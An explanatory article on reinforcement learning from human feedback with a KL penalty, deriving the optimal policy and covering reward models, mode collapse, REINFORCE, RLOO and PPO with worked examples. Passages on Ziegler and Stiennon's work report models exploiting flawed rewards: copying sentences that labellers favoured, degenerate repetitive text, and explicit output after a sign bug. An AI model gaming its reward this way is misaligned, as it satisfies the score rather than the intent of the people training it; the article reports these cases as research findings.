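# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, and how it relates to direct preference optimization

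## How language models are trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Pretraining produces fluent text, but the most likely continuation of a web page is often a poor answer to a question. RLHF makes the responses that people prefer more probable. It usually also subtracts a penalty from the model's reward as the model drifts from its starting version, with drift measured by the KL divergence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, starts from the same trade-off between reward and drift but trains on a fixed collection of response pairs.

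### The language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if the first token of a two-token response has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the response has probability 0.1. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y.

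In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated a language model as a policy π(y|x), with the prompt x as the situation and the response y as the action.

The simplest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. SFT needs someone who can produce a good response, and for some tasks nobody can, although almost anyone can recognise one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem with simulated robots. A person cannot easily steer a many-jointed body through a backflip, but can watch two clips and pick the one that looks more like a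 backflip. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach the movement.

### From comparisons to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to compare samples rather than mark them out of ten because marks had caused problems in an earlier version of their project. Competent labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the new samples. Comparisons are also noisy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

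A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each response, and it needs far more numbers than people can supply. Researchers therefore train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single score r(x, y) instead of token probabilities. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests:

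P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose the first response 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

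Training fits the rewards to the labellers' recorded choices by adjusting the reward model to lower its average loss. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the response the labeller chose and r_l is the reward of the one they rejected. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the response with reward 2, and 1.31 if they chose the other.

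The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers have to set it by convention. The formula also puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, which real preferences do not always fit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison, and that annotators disagree with each other. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error by assuming a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random. Without this assumption, the formula gives a probability close to zero that a labeller will mistakenly choose the much worse of two clips.

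### KL divergence

The other ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved. The model it must stay close to is the reference policy, written π_ref. It is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference, for a given prompt, is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence compares how likely a response is under the policy with how likely it is under the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, policy over reference, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

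Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF uses the order in the formula above, called the reverse KL. It averages over the policy's own responses, so developers can estimate it from text the policy generates during training.

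Because of this order, the penalty is small when the policy drops some of the reference's responses and large when it favours responses that the reference hardly ever gives. If the policy in the example comes to answer "yes" every time, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, although one of the reference's two answers has vanished. If the reference instead gave "yes" a probability of only 0.001 and the policy gave it 0.9, the divergence would be about 5.9 nats.

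### Where the penalty came from

Subtracting a KL penalty from a reward predates RLHF for language models. In control theory, it is part of KL control, in which an agent maximises its reward while staying near a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it to fine-tune pretrained sequence models. They first trained a neural network to continue melodies, kept a frozen copy, and then trained the network further on rewards for obeying rules of music theory, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. They added the penalty because handwritten rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, and the original network had learned the rest from data. They also used the method to generate molecules, and in both cases the rewards came from programs rather than human judgements.

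Christiano and colleagues had the human judgements but no pretrained language model to preserve, since their agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues put the two together. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with a reward model that had learned from human choices, and replaced the plain reward with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

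Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the reverse KL. The weight β sets the price of drift. With β = 0.1, the value they used for news summaries, a response that has become twenty times likelier than it was under the reference loses 0.1 · log 20, or 0.3, from its reward. (The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula, which the next section derives.)

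The researchers gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy varied, and it keeps it in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive. When the researchers removed it from a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A bug once reversed the sign of the reward overnight but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so by morning the model was writing it fluently, whatever the prompt.

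The KL penalty could not correct for bad human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise text using 60,000 human labels. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to test accuracy.

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and others at OpenAI returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback beat one with 12 billion trained only by supervised learning. The team also varied β to see how far they could optimise against the reward model before its scores stopped tracking quality. Past a certain point, labellers found that the summaries got worse. One heavily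 optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI applied this recipe to general requests from users when it trained InstructGPT from GPT-3. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), became the standard description of RLHF. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

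For supervised fine-tuning, labellers wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 on them. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from users of OpenAI's programming interface and some from the labellers. The team made 16 passes over it. The model was overfitting after the first pass, as measured by loss on held-out data, but further passes kept improving both reward-model scores and human ratings.

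**Reward modelling.** For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from the team's models. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which overlap heavily. The reward model overfitted when the team shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt at once instead. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training at the larger size could be unstable. The zero point of the reward is arbitrary, so the team then set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

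**Reinforcement learning.** The last dataset had about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy wrote a response to each prompt, and the reward model scored it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, then adjusted the policy's probabilities. The KL penalty against the SFT model applied at every token. This stage made the model worse at some public benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and translation, so the final version also mixed in ordinary training on pretraining text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this worked better than increasing the KL penalty.

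The team could repeat the reward-modelling and reinforcement learning stages using comparisons of the newest policy's responses, but most comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Part of the gain came from the demonstrations, since SFT alone was better than a well-prompted GPT-3, and reinforcement learning improved on SFT. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of these figures measure approval by people much like those who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found similar preferences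 among labellers who had produced no training data, but they described the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

### On-policy or offline, paired or unpaired

Comparisons of RLHF with DPO often treat two distinctions as one. The first is between on-policy training, where the policy learns from responses it has just generated, and offline training, where it learns from a fixed dataset collected beforehand. The second is between paired updates, which need a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and unpaired updates, which need only a score or label for each individual response.

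The two distinctions are independent, and each of the four combinations has at least one method, all of which Raheja and Pochhi cover:

| | Unpaired update | Paired update |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | RLHF with PPO: the policy writes a response and a reward model scores it | Iterative DPO: the current policy supplies responses for new preference pairs, and DPO trains on them |
| **Offline** | Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO): a fixed dataset labels each response good or bad | DPO: a fixed dataset holds a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt |

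The table lists standard RLHF as "unpaired", even though the method is known for learning from comparisons, because the label describes the policy update and not the human data behind it. Standard RLHF uses the human comparisons to train the reward model before PPO starts. During PPO, the reward model scores each response to one of InstructGPT's 31,000 unlabelled prompts without comparing it to another response to the same prompt.

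Older papers use some of these terms differently. Ziegler and colleagues use "offline" to mean that people labelled only samples from the original model, before reinforcement learning began. Their policy still learned from its own new responses, so those runs were on-policy in the sense used here. A KL penalty can also be used without on-policy training, as Jaques and colleagues did with algorithms that learn from a store of earlier sequences.

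Training on unpaired responses is possible only because the reward model converts comparisons into separate scores, a step in which Raheja and Pochhi see two approximations. The first is that a single score loses any part of the preferences that does not fit on one scale. The second is that the reward model must score responses unlike any that labellers compared, and on-policy training keeps producing such responses as the policy changes. DPO has no separate reward model that could score these responses wrongly, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes a single scale.

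## Reward minus a KL penalty: the objective and its exact solution

Once a reward model has put the responses on a single scale, the rest of RLHF is an optimisation problem. It has an exact solution, which fits on one line but is too large to compute for a real language model. For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = E_{y∼π(·|x)}[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Training averages J over many prompts, but the derivation below can treat each prompt separately because it assumes an ideal policy that can take any distribution on any prompt. Real models have limited capacity and share their weights across prompts, which matters for the dispute about diversity at the end of this section.

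### Deriving the optimum

Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now take out a factor of −β and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the expression under π(y|x) does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that:

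Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting Z(x) · π*(y|x) back into the sum splits the logarithm in two:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π || π* )

Z(x) depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term. That term is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both derive the result this way. Dymetman adds the condition that the reward has an upper bound, which keeps Z finite.

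By the last equation, every other policy falls short of the best possible score by β times its reverse KL to π*, so maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising that divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradients match as well, so a training step that follows the gradient of J is a step towards π*.

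Training is still necessary because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly that of GPT-2, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Gradient methods avoid the sum because log Z(x) is a constant and drops out of the gradient. (DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward, as a later section explains.)

### An example with three responses

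Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimal policy.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
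|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| **Optimum, β = 1** | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| **Optimum, β = 0.5** | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| **Optimum, β = 0.1** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, so it scores 1.03. A policy that always gave the third response would get the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference would be 1.61 nats, so it would score only 0.39, which is lower than the untrained reference's 0.70.

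β works as an exchange rate between reward and drift. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5, the optimal policy gains 0.41 in mean reward for 0.59 nats of extra drift, or about 0.7 per nat, which lies between the two values of β. In general, the optimal policy drifts until one more nat would bring in less than β of extra reward.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β, so a value of β that suits one reward model may be far too large or too small for another.

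Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, which cancels. This is convenient because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability. With several weighted references, their weighted geometric mean replaces π_ref, according to *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), so a response has zero probability under π* if any one of them gives it zero. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, and a small difference in reward can offset a tiny probability. At β = 0.1, a response that the reference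 gives a million times less often than another becomes the more likely of the two under π* if its reward is 1.4 higher. Training may never find such a response, though, because the policy has to produce it first.

Comparing two responses removes Z altogether:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = ( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) · exp( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β )

With a Bradley-Terry reward model, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a labeller prefers the first response to the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of producing the first response rather than the second are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the labellers' odds. At β = 0.1, they are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the tenth power of the labellers' odds. If r₁ − r₂ = 1, labellers prefer the first response about 73% of the time, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the multiplier at β = 0.1 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

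### The reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to give an updated belief. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In one of their examples, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimal policy is then the reference's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

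In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from each reward likewise leaves π* unchanged and gives −2, −1 and 0, whose exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Suppose a checker passes the three responses with those probabilities. If we sample from the reference and discard the failures, the responses make up 18%, 29% and 53% of what remains, which is the optimal policy at β = 1. For β = 0.5, each sample has to pass the check twice, independently. This fits the description in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), where a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update on the evidence and a very weak one to treating the evidence as absolute truth.

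Computing the updated distribution exactly requires Z, so training instead fits a model to that distribution. This is variational inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies the method in general.

Korbak and his co-authors use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the objective is just the average reward, which is highest when the policy gives the best-scoring response every time. If several responses tie for the best score, the policy can divide its probability among them in any way, and varying them earns no more reward on average than repeating one. Better exploration would not change this, and neither would a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues point to losses of fluency and diversity after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation and code generation.

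With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum expected reward. Adding even a tiny KL penalty leaves only one optimal policy, π*. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference with its incorrect answers filtered out, so the correct answers keep their relative probabilities.

The Bayesian interpretation is mathematically exact, but its evidence term is partly a convention. A reward model trained on comparisons does not estimate the probability that a response passes any particular check, and the practitioner chooses β, which sets the strength of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives little help in choosing such settings. The framework also does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, an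 experimental pattern they mention.

They also make a bolder claim, that RLHF succeeds because it approaches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that maximising reward alone leads to degenerate results, while generative distributional control, which approaches a target without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of RLHF. Their more lasting contribution is probably the distinction between two kinds of failure. A developer can choose a bad target, or choose a good one and fail to reach it. Much of the argument over RLHF and diversity is about which of these is happening.

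### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty measures the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and the derivation shows that training also reduces the policy's KL divergence from π*. Both are reverse KLs, with the policy as the first argument. A forward KL has the policy as the second argument and averages over the other distribution's responses instead of the policy's.

Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a region of high probability, such as one of several good ways to answer a question. These terms describe fitting a policy to a target. If the target includes a response that the policy never gives, the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL can stay finite. Reverse KL still penalizes the policy for leaving out the response. The missing response's own term in the sum is zero, but the policy must give its probability to other responses,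 which raises their terms. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, overstates this difference when it concludes that a policy under reverse KL can collapse to one mode "without penalty". In the three-response example at β = 1, a policy that always gives the third response has a reverse KL of 0.64 nats from π*.

How much the direction matters depends on whether the policy can match the target. When GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL settled on one peak and forward KL spread the curve across both. When they used a distribution flexible enough to take any shape, both directions recovered both peaks. *SelecTKD* (2025), a paper on training small models to imitate large ones, sketches a proof that the two directions have the same unique minimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*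 (2026) objects that such proofs assume enough capacity and perfect optimisation, which real models rarely have. The two directions also approach the minimum differently. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows for simple distributions that a gradient step on the reverse KL moves probability more aggressively than one on the forward KL.

Reversing the penalty is a different change, because it moves the target itself. With β · KL(π_ref || π) as the penalty, the optimum becomes

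π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (Λ(x) − r(x, y))

where Λ(x) is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, this gives 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57. The mean reward is 1.35, the same as with the usual penalty, and the two policies look much alike.

The two penalties give increasingly different results as β gets smaller. At β = 0.1, the worst response has a probability of 2.5% under the forward penalty and about five in a billion under the reverse penalty. That probability falls only in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even under the forward penalty, the policy can put nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the gap in reward is large enough relative to β. In the example, the best response reaches 99%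 at a β of about 0.018 with the forward penalty and about 0.2 with the reverse one.

GX-Chen and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that a forward KL penalty simply makes training mass-covering. The gradient of the penalized objective does not, in general, match the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The objective's optimum can also put probability on responses that the reference never gives, if their reward is higher than that of every response the reference does give.

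Lambert reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. This also goes against the usual intuition, which is that supervised fine-tuning should forget less because it minimises a forward KL to its training data. Lambert's explanation is that a pretrained model already has many modes. Minimising reverse KL, as reinforcement learning does, can move one of them towards the new task and leave the rest alone, while minimising forward KL takes probability from the old modes to cover the new data.

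### Does reverse KL cause mode collapse?

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, a change that researchers call mode collapse or diversity collapse. Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks the answer. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), the trained model is more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but given many attempts it can do worse than it did before training.

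Reverse KL is a common explanation for mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that existing methods are susceptible to collapse because they minimise reverse KL, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes other divergences as penalties to preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the target distribution is often already concentrated, so a policy that matched it exactly would still lack variety.

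Small values of β are one reason. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1, the better one is more than 10^43 times as likely under π* at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. π* does give some probability to every response that the reference allows, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty therefore prevents mode collapse. But users will almost never see a response with a probability of five in a billion.

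The other reason is equal rewards. If two correct answers both earn 1, the ratio formula keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β. An answer that was 15 times rarer stays 15 times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want all high-reward responses to have high probability. The reference itself does not meet that demanding standard here, and the penalty preserves its imbalance without making it worse.

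When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the policy favors. In one simulation, a response with a reward of 1.0 was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference than a response with a reward of 0.75. The formula predicts that the higher-reward response becomes the more likely of the two when β falls below 0.132, and in the trained policy this change occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

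The researchers then trained the small language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs, which covered a range of β values and random seeds, collapsed to a single answer. This was usually 1, which was already more likely under the starting model. Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good but rare responses by β · log( π_ref(z|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where z is a good response that the reference gives often. This cancels the difference between the two responses' reference probabilities, so the new target gives all good responses the same probability. Many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often, and the method worked with either direction of the KL penalty.

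MARA's success shows that changing the target can restore variety, but the target alone doesn't easily explain why the ordinary runs collapsed. With equal rewards, π* keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that model almost never wrote 2, a policy that writes only 1 is less varied than π*, and something in the training must have caused the difference.

Sampling noise is one possible cause of falling entropy, which measures how varied a model's responses are. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analysed a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with the same reward for all of them. The average update is zero because no response is favoured, but individual updates are not, and their accumulated noise lowers the expected entropy under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. This resembles genetic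 drift, in which a neutral gene variant can take over a small population by luck. Entropy fell on average even when every sample received a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of the most frequent responses most often.

Limited capacity is another possible explanation, and it makes the direction of the KL matter. Dymetman considers five possible answers, three of them correct, and two imperfect policies. The first is right 93% of the time and stays close to the reference's mix of correct answers. The second is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. With his numbers, the second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.06. A fully flexible policy would beat both by matching π*. A model that cannot match π* is limited to policies like these two, and when β is small, a little extra accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

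So reverse KL doesn't explain collapse well in an ideal policy, though it could plausibly contribute to collapse in a real one. The penalty itself encourages variety, since −KL(π || π_ref) equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of the policy's responses under the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, with the KL term opposing it. GX-Chen and colleagues have also softened their wording. In their 2025 abstract, they say that variety depends "primarily on other factors" than the direction of the penalty. In the abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* as presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they say instead that the penalty shapes both the target and the divergence that training minimises.

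More variety does not always improve task performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and reverse KL gave better results. It suggests this was because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematical reasoning.

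## How unpaired on-policy training works

The optimal policy π* is too large to compute, so RLHF approximates it by trial and error. The policy generates responses, and each update shifts probability from the worse responses to the better ones.

### One training step

1. The system draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt, sampling one token at a time. The system stores the log-probability of every token.
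3. The reward model reads each finished response with its prompt and returns a score.
4. The reference policy reads the same text, without generating anything, and returns the log-probability it would have given each token. The difference from the policy's own log-probability is the log-ratio, and the system subtracts β times this from the score.
5. The system subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward to expect for that prompt. The result is the response's advantage.
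6. A gradient step adjusts the policy's weights to raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower it for those with negative ones.
7. The system discards the responses and starts again with the updated policy.

The reward model and the reference policy stay frozen throughout. At step 5, PPO also uses a fourth model, the value model, which supplies the baseline and trains alongside the policy.

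In step 3, a reward model can give unpredictable scores to responses cut off by the developers' length limit. Lambert recommends scoring only the responses that finish and giving the rest a fixed penalty.

### The REINFORCE gradient

As before, R(x, y) is the penalised reward, or the reward minus β times the log-ratio, and the objective J is its average over the policy's responses. Step 6 needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. If we treat R as a fixed number for the moment, then

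∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) · ∇π(y|x)

This sum again runs over every possible response. The way round it is a rule of calculus, ∇log π = ∇π / π, which means that ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E_{y∼π}[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The gradient is now an average over the policy's own responses, so a sample of responses can estimate it. For each sampled response, the system finds the direction that makes the response more likely and multiplies it by the penalised reward. It then averages the results. This method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so ordinary training software can compute the gradient. The reward is only a multiplier, so it can come from any source, including a program that checks answers.

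R is not really a fixed number, because the penalty inside it depends on π. Differentiating the penalty adds the term −β · E[∇log π], but this is zero:

E_{y∼π}[ ∇log π(y|x) ] = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the changes in them cancel out.

### Why a baseline helps

The same identity lets us subtract a baseline b from R. If b does not depend on the sampled response, the average of b · ∇log π is also zero. Replacing R with the advantage A = R − b therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can make individual estimates far less noisy.

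Suppose a policy has a single weight w and chooses between two responses, giving the first with probability σ(w). The first response has reward 11 and the second has reward 10. At w = 0, both have probability 0.5, and ∇log π is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, sampling the first response gives a gradient estimate of 5.5 and sampling the second gives −5. These average to 0.25, which is the correct gradient, but each estimate is off by 5.25 and the second has the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages (reward minus baseline) are 0.5 and −0.5, and both samples give exactly 0.25.

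This problem is common with reward models because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary. The simplest remedy is to subtract the average of all rewards so far from each reward. A separate baseline for each prompt usually works better, since some prompts get high scores whatever the response.

### An example with four responses

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average penalised reward of the other responses to that prompt. In this example, the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1.

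| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Penalised reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **2** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| **3** | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **4** | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The update raises the probability of responses 1 and 3 and lowers that of 2 and 4. Response 1 is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference, so the KL penalty subtracts 0.2 from its reward. Response 4 is less likely than it was under the reference, so the penalty term adds 0.1 to its reward. Without the penalty, their advantages would have been 0.8 and −0.8.

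Raising β to 0.4 makes all four penalised rewards 0.2 and all the advantages zero. At β = 0.5, response 1 has a penalised reward of 0 and response 4 has 0.3, so the update makes response 1 less likely even though it has the highest score. The formula for π* explains these results. It implies that log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, so under the optimal policy every response has the same penalised reward, β · log Z, and training stops. At β = 0.4 these four responses already have the relative probabilities that π* would give them, while at β = 0.5 the policy has drifted too far from π_ref.

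### Why the update is unpaired

The four responses to a prompt are grouped only to estimate the baseline, so they affect one another's baselines. The update has no preferred and rejected response, and any number of the four can have positive advantages. A running average or a value model could estimate the baseline with one response per prompt, and the expected gradient would be the same.

The distinction is hardest to see with two responses per prompt. RLOO's advantages are then R₁ − R₂ and R₂ − R₁, so the update uses only the difference between the two penalised rewards. It still estimates the REINFORCE gradient. The update depends on the size of the difference as well as its sign, and is zero when the rewards are equal.

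### PPO

InstructGPT and most other early RLHF systems used PPO, which adds a value model and a clipped ratio to REINFORCE.

PPO treats each token as a separate action. Every token pays its own share of the KL penalty, and the last one also receives the reward model's score. The value model V predicts, at each point in the response, how much penalised reward is still to come. Call the reward at token t r_t and the prediction just before it V_t. The prediction error is then

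δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

and the advantage combines this error with later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose V is 0.8 before a token that introduces a factual mistake and 0.3 after it. With λ = 0 and a negligible KL penalty, that token has an advantage of −0.5, even if the rest of the response is good. RLOO would give every token in the response the same advantage. However, the λ = 0 estimate is biased because the value model's predictions are often wrong. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the full remaining reward minus V_t, which is unbiased but noisier.

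The clipped ratio lets PPO take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) / π_old(y_t | x, y_{<t})

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch and y_{<t} is the response so far. It then maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

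where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it. If its advantage is positive, the gradient pushes its probability up until it passes 0.12 and then vanishes. If its advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes below 0.08. The minimum keeps the gradient alive when a token has moved the wrong way, so later steps can still bring it back.

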